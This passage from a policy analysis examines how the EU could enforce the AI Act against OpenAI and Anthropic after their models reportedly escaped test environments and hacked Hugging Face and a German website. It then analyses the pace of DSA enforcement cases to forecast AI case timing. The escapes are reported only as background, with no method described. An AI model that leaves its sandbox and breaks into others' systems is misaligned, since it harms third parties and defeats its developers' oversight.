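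Officials quoted by Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said the Commission heard about both incidents before the public did. Their account contradicts Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of OpenAI's escape from a company blog post. The officials spoke two days before the AI Office's powers began and left open whether they would follow up more formally.

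On 7 September, MLex (2026) reported that another hacking incident involving OpenAI's models had come to light the week before, this time aimed at a German website.

### When the requests went out

Some reports date the requests for information to late August and others to October. The most likely explanation is that the AI Office sent two rounds.

The August round, which Mätzler dates to 24 August, was general. Two days later, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had contacted some developers of the most advanced models that week. The Office asked them how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

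Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said that not every provider had received the security questions, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. OpenAI and Anthropic may or may not have received these questions in August.

A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). That number probably covers both sets of questions, since Virkkunen described a much smaller group for the security questions.

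The October round of requests was about the incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission wrote to both companies that month to ask for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. The Commission's account of the scientific panel's work supports the October date, because the panel contributed questions to the requests after meeting Virkkunen on 9 October.

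Virkkunen's speech in Dublin on 14 October made the dates harder to follow. She said that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that she did not name any companies. Her three subjects match the August questions, so she may have meant the earlier round. On the same day, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. If the panel's questions were in the requests that Euronews described, the Office must have sent them between 9 and 14 October.

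The Commission was "investigating" the companies only in a loose sense. On 4 December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". This exemption is unlikely to help OpenAI or Anthropic much, because both train models for commercial use, and testing a model before launch has a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one. It would better suit an experimental model that a company never meant to offer to customers.

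Article 2(8) is a stronger defence. It excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", in the wording quoted by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny relays his view that lawmakers never imagined that agents would escape during tests.

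Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An escape fits that definition poorly because, by OpenAI's account, its models left the test environment without human direction, so the company was not running a trial on Hugging Face.

#### Does an escape bring a model under the Act?

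An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act while a model is being tested. The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market", as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

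The comparison is a good argument for regulating such tests, but it does not change what the Act says. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI was not supplying anything to Hugging Face. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service, and he seems to be right on this point.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. A gap would be a good reason to amend the Act, but a weaker reason to interpret it as if the gap did not exist. Other laws still apply to the break-in. For example, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, though OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

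#### Does internal use count?

The Commission has a better argument if employees were already using the models for their ordinary work. It told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Apollo Research similarly argues that Article 2(8) covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external. Internal deployment could begin months before public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for half a year before releasing it.

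This argument applies only to use within the EU, because the Act's definitions limit putting a system into service for a company's own use to use there. Use by staff in Dublin would therefore count, but use by engineers in San Francisco would not.

The preamble gives some support to each side. It exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

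#### Was one of the models already on the market?

The simplest argument for applying the Act is that customers may already have been using one of the models, since Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release. Arnold and Llerena describe just one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. However, MLex refers to both as unreleased.

If OpenAI had released Sol in the EU before the test, it could not rely on Article 2(8) for that model. It could still argue that the other model did the damage, or that the version of Sol in the test differed from the public one. The same question arises for Anthropic, because Euronews called its Claude model "recent" without giving a release date. These facts may matter more than any theory about escaped agents, and the companies' replies to the AI Office should settle them.

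Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. He told MLex that deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to be very broad. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Saying otherwise would have weakened the Commission's position against the two companies.

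### Poor risk assessment as an infringement

Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources suggested another basis for a case, which is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The Commission could then examine what the company did before the test, without deciding whether an escaped agent is "on the market". For example, it could ask whether anyone had considered that the model might escape, and whether staff had seen warning signs in earlier tests.

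The companies could reply that Article 2 determines whether the Act applies, so Article 55 cannot cover an activity that Article 2(8) excludes. On this reading, the risks from "development" in Article 55 are those that remain in the released model, such as a flaw planted in the training data.

The Commission could answer that OpenAI and Anthropic already have models on the EU market and owe the Article 55 duties for those models, including testing. A European Commission press release on AI and cybersecurity states that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. It would be strange for the Act to require these tests but let companies run them dangerously. This answer is stronger for a model already on the market than for one the company has not yet decided to release, because the duty to evaluate an unreleased model may never arise.

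Even if Article 55 applies, an escape does not prove a breach, because a company can carefully assess and reduce a risk, as the article requires, without eliminating it. But two leading companies had similar incidents within weeks of each other, which makes it hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. The best evidence would be documents from before the tests. If OpenAI's staff had written in June that the test environment was too weak and managers had gone ahead, the Commission would have a much stronger case than if the company had reasonably believed the environment was secure.

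Timing is also a problem. Both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August 2026, so a fine for the July escapes alone would raise the dispute over conduct in the gap year. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the companies' precautions were still inadequate after that date. The incident with the German website could therefore help if it took place in August or later.

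### Did the companies have to report the incidents?

Reporting a serious incident, as Article 55 requires, is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the Commission's guidance described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal analysis for Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require companies to report future ones. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the incident. If Bastians and Herbosch are right that it had to, a company that kept a similar incident secret would have broken the law even if nobody was at fault for the escape.

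The Act's definition of a serious incident shows how much could depend on the facts. It covers:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in at a software platform does not obviously belong on this list, unless it damages property or exposes people's personal data. The code of practice covers such incidents more clearly. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack, it had until 21 July to report. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly that day, having already informed the Commission.

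If an unreleased model escaped from a test next time and spent an hour in another company's network without damaging anything, the provider could argue that Article 2(8) exempts the model and that the incident was not serious. The AI Office might then never hear of the near miss, although it would be a useful warning. Members of the scientific panel raised a similar worry in October, telling Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report.

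The reporting duty is probably a poor basis for a case over the July incidents, because both companies told the Commission before they told the public. The Commission would have to show that they reported too late or left out something important. It could compare their first reports with their October replies, and a serious discrepancy might be easier to prove than that a test environment was badly designed.

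### Which powers the Commission has used

The table shows how far the Commission had publicly gone with each power or step by early December, and what it could do next in these two cases.

| Power or step | Publicly known use | Possible use against OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Sent to both companies | Ask about gaps in their replies |
| Model evaluation | None | Test how readily a model tries to leave a test environment |
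| Request for measures, including restriction | None | Require stronger test environments or limit a model's supply |
| Interim measures | None | Hold back a release, if the power is valid |
| Formal proceedings | None, but reportedly in preparation | Set out the suspected breach |
| Fine | None | Penalise a proven breach |

An evaluation would make sense if the replies do not show how likely another escape is. The Office could evaluate a released model without any dispute over Article 2(8), and might also learn something about unreleased models from the same company. But a convincing test of whether a model can escape needs a secure environment and people who know how to build one. The European Commission plans to set up an EU evaluation capacity that covers cybersecurity, but expects it to start work only in 2027.

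Staffing is a further limit. The think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model on the European market, but the Commission can back that request only with a fine. Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. He is wrong about the law but has a point in practice. When a model escapes during internal tests, a request for safer test environments would be more useful than a restriction.

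### What formal proceedings would add

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open proceedings against both companies that month, but that the decision could be delayed until January. Opening proceedings would mainly make a fine possible.

The Commission would probably also have to say which duties it suspects OpenAI and Anthropic of breaching, and so whether it is relying on the escapes themselves, on poor risk assessment or on late reporting. The two cases could differ, because the companies ran different tests with different models. If only one company had tested a model already on the market, the Commission might have a solid case against that company and a doubtful one against the other.

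The courts are unlikely to rule on the exemption soon, because a company probably cannot challenge the opening of a case and would have to wait for a fine. They might rule earlier if the Commission demanded access to an unreleased model for an evaluation. That demand would require a formal decision, which the company could ask the General Court to annul, arguing that Article 2(8) exempts the model.

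## How long DSA cases have taken

The Commission issued its three DSA fines 574, 718 and 858 days (about 19 to 28 months) after opening the cases. These figures understate how long cases take because they leave out those that are still undecided. Of the 13 cases the Commission had opened by early December 2026, only two seem to have ended completely.

### The record so far

The dates used for the table come from the European Commission's list of enforcement actions, last updated on 6 November 2026, and from two later press releases about Meta. Each duration is the number of days since the Commission opened formal proceedings.

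| Case | Opened | First preliminary findings | Binding commitments | Fine | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 Dec 2023 | 207 | – | 718 | Partly open, day 1,083 |
| TikTok | 19 Feb 2024 | 451 | 655 | – | Partly open, day 1,020 |
| AliExpress | 14 Mar 2024 | 461 | 461 | 858 | Apparently closed |
| TikTok Lite | 22 Apr 2024 | – | 105 | – | Closed |
| Meta | 30 Apr 2024 | 542 | 944 | – | Partly open, day 949 |
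| Meta, minors and addictive design | 16 May 2024 | 713 | – | – | Open, day 933 |
| Temu | 31 Oct 2024 | 270 | – | 574 | Partly open, day 765 |
| TikTok, elections | 17 Dec 2024 | – | – | – | Open, day 718 |
| Pornography platforms | 27 May 2025 | 303 | – | – | Open, day 557 |
| X, Grok | 26 Jan 2026 | – | – | – | Open, day 313 |
| Shein | 17 Feb 2026 | – | – | – | Open, day 291 |
| Snapchat | 26 Mar 2026 | – | – | – | Open, day 254 |
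| Booking.com | 21 Oct 2026 | – | – | – | Open, day 45 |

The four pornography platforms count as one case because the Commission opened proceedings against all four on the same day and later announced its findings together. The list shows no findings for XVideos, but *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) includes XVideos among the sites that received findings.

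The list also does not show which TikTok case each set of findings belongs to. They all appear in the table under the February 2024 case, because none concerns TikTok Lite or elections, the subjects of the other two cases.

The choice of starting date can more than double the measured length of a case. The Commission opened its case against Meta on 30 April 2024 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026), and the settlement came 944 days later. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the case opened with the preliminary findings in October 2025, which would make it 402 days long.

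### Where the time goes

The Commission took between 207 days (for X) and 713 days (for Meta's case about minors and addictive design) to issue its first preliminary findings after opening a case. The median for the seven cases with findings is 451 days. TikTok's election case has gone 718 days without any announced findings, longer than any of those seven, although the Commission opened it unusually quickly.

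After issuing its preliminary findings, the Commission took another 304 days to fine Temu, 397 to fine AliExpress and 511 to fine X. This was more than half the length of the Temu and X cases and almost half for AliExpress. The minimum time a platform gets to reply to the findings accounts for only 14 of those days.

The four sets of binding commitments, which Peers describes as "in effect, a settlement", took a median of 558 days, compared with 718 for the three fines. Without TikTok Lite's, which took only 105 days, the median for commitments rises to 655 days and the gap shrinks from 160 days to 63. Meta's commitments took longer than any fine so far.

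When journalists asked why procedures were taking so long, a Commission spokesperson said platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in the other investigations, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). This explains why those cases have not settled, but not why the Commission has not decided them, since it can issue a non-compliance decision without the company's agreement.

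Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, gave more general reasons for how long cases take: due process, the rights of everyone involved, and the legal and technical complexity of each case. These are plausible, but the public record does not show how much time each adds.

Users may wait even longer for a product to change. The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on day 725 and X's on day 940, and both companies then needed time to carry out their plans. Meta has four months to implement its commitments, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, so its deadline is the end of March 2027, 35 months after the case opened.

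### The time before a case opens

The Commission had usually been asking a company questions for months before it opened a case. The table shows how many days before opening each case the Commission sent its first listed request for information and its last.

| Service | From first request | From last request |
|---|---|---|
| X | 67 | 67 |
| TikTok, February 2024 case | 123 | 32 |
| Temu | 125 | 20 |
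| AliExpress | 129 | 56 |
| Facebook and Instagram, April 2024 case | 194 | 47 |
| Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos | 348 | 221 |
| Shein | 599 | 83 |
| Snapchat | 867 | 167 |
| Booking.com | 1,007 | 393 |

The three cases with fines are considerably longer when counted from the first request, at 699 days for Temu, 785 for X and 987 for AliExpress.

However, an early request may be unrelated to the later case. Booking.com received its first request in the broad round of January 2024, so it is weak evidence that the Commission suspected Booking.com in particular. Even the September 2025 request went out on the same day as requests to the App Store, Bing and Google Search. The 1,007 days are best treated as an upper limit on how long the Commission had been looking into the matter.

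The increase from 67 days to 1,007 also does not prove that the Commission has become slower to open cases. When their cases opened, X had been under the extra duties for less than four months and Booking.com for more than three years, so X's gap could not have reached 1,007 days.

Temu and Shein are a fairer comparison, because the Commission sent both shopping platforms their first request for information on 28 June 2024. It opened a case against Temu about four months later, but took almost 20 months to open one against Shein. By then the Temu case was 474 days old, and the Commission fined Temu 100 days later. The Commission may have had stronger evidence against Temu, or too few staff to run both cases at once, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

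The Commission can move much faster when it sees an urgent problem. It opened the TikTok Lite case five days after asking about the app, and the election case 18 days after its last request to TikTok.

### Counting the unfinished cases

Averaging only finished cases understates how long a case takes, because the quick ones finish first. Shein's case opened in February 2026, so it could be finished today only if the Commission had decided it in less than 291 days. If it takes three years, it will not enter the average until 2029.

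Shein's case has already lasted 291 days without a result, and leaving it out would discard that useful information. Statisticians include such cases by using a "survival estimate". They first used the method to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. Here a case "survives" until its first result, meaning a fine or binding commitments on any part of it.

The calculation takes the results in order and, for each one, counts the cases that had lasted that long without a result. Twelve of the 13 cases had reached day 105; the other, Booking.com's, was only 45 days old. One of the twelve, TikTok Lite, settled that day, so the estimated share without a result is 11/12, or 92%. Eight cases had reached day 461 without a result, and one of them, AliExpress, settled that day, which lowers the estimate to 92% × 7/8, or 80%.

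| Day | Cases that had reached this day without a result | Case with a result that day | Estimated share still without a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 12 | TikTok Lite | 92% |
| 461 | 8 | AliExpress | 80% |
| 574 | 6 | Temu | 67% |
| 655 | 5 | TikTok | 53% |
| 718 | 4 | X | 40% |
| 944 | 1 | Meta | 0% |

The estimated share of cases still without a first result drops below half on day 718, so the median time to a first result is about two years. The median for the six cases that already have a result is 615 days. The final 0% is weak evidence because only one case, against Meta, was left in the calculation by day 944. Meta's other case was still undecided on day 933 and could easily last beyond day 944.

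Even this estimate understates how long cases take, because it counts a case as finished once the Commission has settled or decided any part of it. The case against X, for example, counts as finished on day 718, although the Commission has still not resolved the concerns that started it.

If a case counts as finished only when no part remains open, only TikTok Lite and AliExpress have finished, taking an average of 482 days. Using the survival method, an estimated 73% of cases are still open after 858 days. This method can't give a median because the estimated share of open cases never falls to 50%.

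Both versions assume that the newer cases will develop like the older ones. The newer cases could go faster now that the Commission has some experience, or slower if companies fight harder after seeing the first fines.

### TikTok and Meta, part by part

The broad cases against TikTok and Meta combine several investigations that move at different speeds, so the table splits the cases by subject. It leaves out parts without preliminary findings.

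| Part | Preliminary findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, advertising archive | Day 451 | Commitments, day 655 |
| TikTok, researchers' access to data | Day 613 | None yet |
| TikTok, addictive design | Day 718 | None yet |
| TikTok, protection of minors | Day 886 | None yet |
| TikTok, "rabbit holes" | Day 991 | None yet |
| Meta, reporting tools and appeals | Day 542 | Commitments, day 944 |
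| Meta, researchers' access to data | Day 542 | None yet |
| Meta, scam advertisements | Day 947 | None yet |
| Meta, children under 13 | Day 713 | None yet |
| Meta, addictive design | Day 785 | None yet |

TikTok settled the dispute over its advertising archive about seven months after the findings of May 2025, with commitments that covered all of the Commission's concerns, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. But the Commission was still issuing new findings in the same case almost a year later. The latest findings are about "rabbit holes", in which the For You feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, treats them as part of a series that includes the February findings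 on addictive design and the July findings on minors.

The case against Meta, opened in April 2024, also progressed unevenly. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's commitments on reporting tools and appeals. Three days later, on day 947 of the case, it sent Meta new preliminary findings on scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risk from these advertisements stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessment reports. If that is right, much of the suspected breach continued while the case was open.

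The Commission is still investigating other parts of the case and has reached no findings on disinformation, the visibility of political content or the lack of a tool for outsiders to follow elections in real time. Its findings on researchers' access are also unresolved, according to Stanciuc.

EUbusiness reports in *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) that the Commission also adopted two decisions to close parts of the investigation on 30 November, because the conditions for continuing were not met. The Commission told Ströbele Romero, for *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026), that closing the proceedings did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings.

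In Meta's other case, the Commission announced findings on children under 13 in April 2026 and on addictive design in July. It is still investigating other possible breaches, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026). In late August, just after Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use of its apps in some US states, a spokesman said that "the ball is in Meta's court", according to The Local's *EU demands Meta to protect our kids after US settlement* (2026). The Commission expected Meta to offer commitments in Europe too. By early December, the Commission had announced neither commitments nor a fine in that case.

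### Are some kinds of case faster?

#### Type of infringement

The three results on risks (TikTok Lite, Temu and AliExpress's fine) took an average of 512 days. The four on transparency, design and users' rights (X, TikTok's archive, AliExpress's commitments and Meta's reporting tools) took an average of 695 days. The comparison is misleading because most of the slow disputes over risks are still open and therefore missing from the first average.

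Comparing findings within the same case gives a better answer, because the company and the starting date are the same. The Commission finished its preliminary work on TikTok's archive and researchers' access before it reached addictive design, minors or rabbit holes. In Meta's April 2024 case, it dealt with reporting tools and researchers' access 405 days before it dealt with scam advertisements. The X case followed the same order. The Commission probably reaches the narrow rules first because a breach of one is easier to prove than a failure to reduce a risk.

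Some disputes over risks still move quickly. The Commission reached findings against Temu in 270 days and the pornography platforms in 303, faster than it did over TikTok's archive. The evidence in both cases was unusually easy to get, since testers could buy Temu's products and anyone could see that the pornography sites relied on visitors to declare their own age. The speed of a case may therefore depend more on how easily officials can observe the problem than on which article of the DSA a platform broke.

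#### Sector

Cases against shopping platforms have been more likely to lead to a fine than cases against social media services. The Commission opened two cases against shopping platforms before 2025, and both led to fines. Of the six it opened against social media services in the same period, only the X case led to a fine. The visible evidence of illegal products could explain the difference, but so could the scope of the cases or political pressure. Two shopping platforms are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the Shein case has not yet produced findings.

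#### Year of opening

The cases opened in early 2024 were slow to reach preliminary findings. Excluding TikTok Lite, which never reached that stage, the four cases opened between February and May 2024 took 451 to 713 days. The Temu case, opened in October 2024, and the pornography case, opened in May 2025, took around 300 days or less. The Commission may have learned to work faster or chosen narrower cases.

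Three other cases make it doubtful that findings are steadily coming faster. The X case, the oldest, reached its first findings in only 207 days. TikTok's election case is newer than the Temu case and still has no findings. The Grok case, opened in January 2026, has already lasted longer than the Temu and pornography cases took to reach their first findings.

#### How much 13 cases can show

The survival estimate is very imprecise. The estimated share of cases without any result after 718 days is 40%, but the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 75%. The median stays at 718 days if the pornography platforms are counted as four cases instead of one, which is also reasonable, but falls to 655 days if X is left out.

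The formula also treats the cases as independent, which they are not. Seven of the 13 concern Meta, TikTok or X, and the same officials may have to divide their time between several cases against one company. A single event, such as a court ruling on X's fine or a broad settlement with Meta, could shorten or lengthen several cases.

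## Whether DSA durations predict slow action on frontier models

If the Commission opened AI Act proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in mid-December 2026 and worked at the pace of its three DSA fines, it would impose a fine between July 2028 and April 2029. This is a reasonable first guess at the timing of a fine, but a company could change its behaviour much sooner.

### The forecast and the pace of AI

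METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The AI case in the table starts on 15 December 2026.

| Pace | Days to a fine | Date of the AI Act fine | Doublings by then |
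|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | 574 | July 2028 | 5.2 |
| X | 718 | December 2028 | 6.6 |
| AliExpress | 858 | April 2029 | 7.8 |

METR estimates that the best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If a case against a frontier model took as long as the DSA case against X and the trend continued, that length would double six to seven times during the case, a factor of about 94. Models would then complete tasks of about 2,500 hours by December 2028, which is more than a year of full-time work.

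The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change that small still gives about six to seven doublings. The task lengths are less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is much less certain that the trend describes ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff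 considered none of the designs useful. The AI Office therefore probably can't make up for a lack of experts by having a model design its tests.

Even if progress were several times slower, a fine in late 2028 would concern models no longer considered advanced. The Commission might spend two years proving that a test environment was too weak to contain a model from 2026, which would be little evidence of whether the company's new environment can contain a model from 2028. The fine could still be useful, because the duties in Article 55 fall on the provider and apply again to each new model with systemic risk.

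Task length measures a model's ability, not how well a company controls it, so the comparison does not show that the danger would grow 94-fold. The Commission can also test models and request changes long before it imposes a fine, so it would not necessarily be inactive in the meantime.

The forecast also assumes that there will be a fine. Of the eight DSA cases that have reached day 718, only two, against Temu and X, had led to a fine by then. On that record, a new case has about a one in four chance of leading to a fine within two years.

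### Why an AI case could take as long

The Commission would handle an AI case much as it handles a DSA case. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission*, reported that the Commission was drafting the AI Act's procedures by "drawing on precedents". The resulting procedures give companies similar rights to reply and to see the case file, so the Commission will have similar disputes over confidential documents.

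The first AI case would also raise harder legal questions than the first DSA fine did. The Commission fined X over three fairly narrow rules, and still needed 511 days after its preliminary findings. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would require it to show first that the AI Act applies to a model that escaped during testing, and then that the company did too little to reduce a systemic risk. The only DSA fine for inadequate mitigation, on AliExpress, took the longest of the three DSA fines. An AI case that relies on the same kind of duty could well take as long.

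### How many people the AI Office has

Published figures for the AI Office differ mainly because they count different groups of staff:

- The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. Virkkunen gave a figure of over 40 for the AI safety unit in the parliamentary reply reported by Agence Europe, which is probably the same unit.
- That unit and the one for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.
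- The whole Office had roughly 165, according to the news site Forkast. Many of them do other work, so this figure is a poor guide to its capacity for cases about models.

The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. That is fewer than the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 for the two units.

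Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups, including Voss, complained in May 2026 that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. They seem to be right, although it is hard to say how many days the shortage would add to a case. Thirty-six people can surely work on two cases, but they also have to follow new models from every other large provider, and a case occupies them for years. Anyone who joins in late 2027 would be too late to help with the early evidence.

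The Office can partly fill the gap with outside experts. It can call on the scientific panel, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser (European Commission). These experts can help with a test, but permanent officials still have to manage the case and write the decision.

### Did American pressure delay DSA decisions?

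The best evidence of political delay concerns X. *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk's X amid US trade talks* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, cited three officials who said the Commission would miss its target of finishing the probe before the summer recess. They expected a decision once the trade negotiations with the United States became clearer. "It's all tied up," one said. President Trump had just threatened a 30% tariff on EU goods from 1 August.

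The Commission replied that its enforcement was independent of the trade negotiations. Newman (2025), in *EU’s X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics*, also attributed the delay to procedure. The political and procedural explanations could both be partly true, because the DSA sets no deadline for a decision, and officials with procedural work left to finish have little reason to hurry during trade talks.

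The Commission fined X on 5 December, about four months after the recess began. If politics caused all four months of delay, the case would otherwise have taken about 590 days, close to the 574 days for Temu's. American pressure could therefore explain why X's case took longer than Temu's, but not why a case without that delay still takes more than a year and a half.

The other DSA cases also provide little evidence that American companies get slower treatment. Among the eight cases that have reached day 718, one of the three against American companies has led to a fine, as have two of the five against Chinese-owned companies. The slowest of the three fines was against AliExpress, which has a Chinese owner.

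Outside the DSA, the Commission delayed a competition fine on Google in September 2025 after American threats. *Blackmail or realpolitik?* (Di Sario, 2025) reports that critics called this capitulation, while some analysts thought it was good strategy. The delay was short, and the Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine on 5 September. Tech Policy Press' *Enforcement of EU's Tech Laws Should Not Be Traded Away* reasonably argues that postponing a fine does not amount to abandoning enforcement, but makes the American claim that these fines are trade barriers look more legitimate.

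In July 2026 the Commission enforced EU tech rules despite an open threat of US retaliation. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July that lawmakers wanted an investigation of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA, "even as Trump threatened retaliation", according to the headline above McNeil's (2026) report, *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown*. Trump announced an investigation the next day (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

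The decision on the AI cases coincides with another dispute. The US Trade Representative has proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods and is taking comments until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Although the proposal concerns manufacturing, not digital rules, the Commission may prefer not to start a second argument in the same weeks. Bloomberg's sources said the AI cases could slip to January, but nobody has reported a connection between that possible delay and the tariff proposal.

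The US might put less pressure on the EU over escaped AI agents than over X. Vice-President JD Vance presented the X case as an attack on free speech, according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Elon Musk’s X €120m for transparency violations* (2025). That complaint would make little sense against a case about a model that broke into another company's network. Stan reports that within days of the Hugging Face incident, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed a law requiring developers of expensive models to be able to shut them down. However, Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). He might well object to any large fine on an American laboratory.

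### Reasons to expect a faster case

The strongest reason to expect faster action is that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents themselves. In the case against TikTok over Romania's election, the Commission has to investigate whether the suspected manipulation happened and how the platform contributed, whereas nobody disputes that the AI models escaped. The Commission's evidence about Temu was also unusually clear, and it reached preliminary findings in that case in 270 days. But the Commission would still have to establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic had taken adequate precautions.

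The Commission can also test a model, request changes and perhaps order interim measures before it opens an AI case, so it could start the case with much of the evidence already collected. Stan reports that the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Since August, however, a provider that refuses access has risked a fine.

Three years of DSA practice should also help. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began. The first DSA requests came about seven weeks after the duties for very large platforms started. The AI Office has since lost this lead. The Commission opened its first DSA case less than four months after those duties began, while an AI case opened in mid-December would come about four and a half months after the AI Office's powers started.

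The people with this experience also work mainly in the DSA team, not the AI Office. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments. Even if the AI Office copies the DSA's rules, it can only learn from DSA staff how to settle a dispute over 5,000 confidential documents.

Having few companies to supervise is less of an advantage for the AI Office than it seems. The 28 designated services that the Commission supervises under the DSA belong to only about 20 corporate groups, while the AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies. The Office can concentrate on the few that make the most advanced models, but each of those has many models and updates them often.

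### Reasons to expect a slower case

There is no agreed test for whether a model poses too great a systemic risk. In the Temu case, testers could buy a charger and check it against a safety standard. No such standard exists for measuring how likely a model is to leave a test environment, or for how low that likelihood has to be. The Commission would have to set its own standard and defend it.

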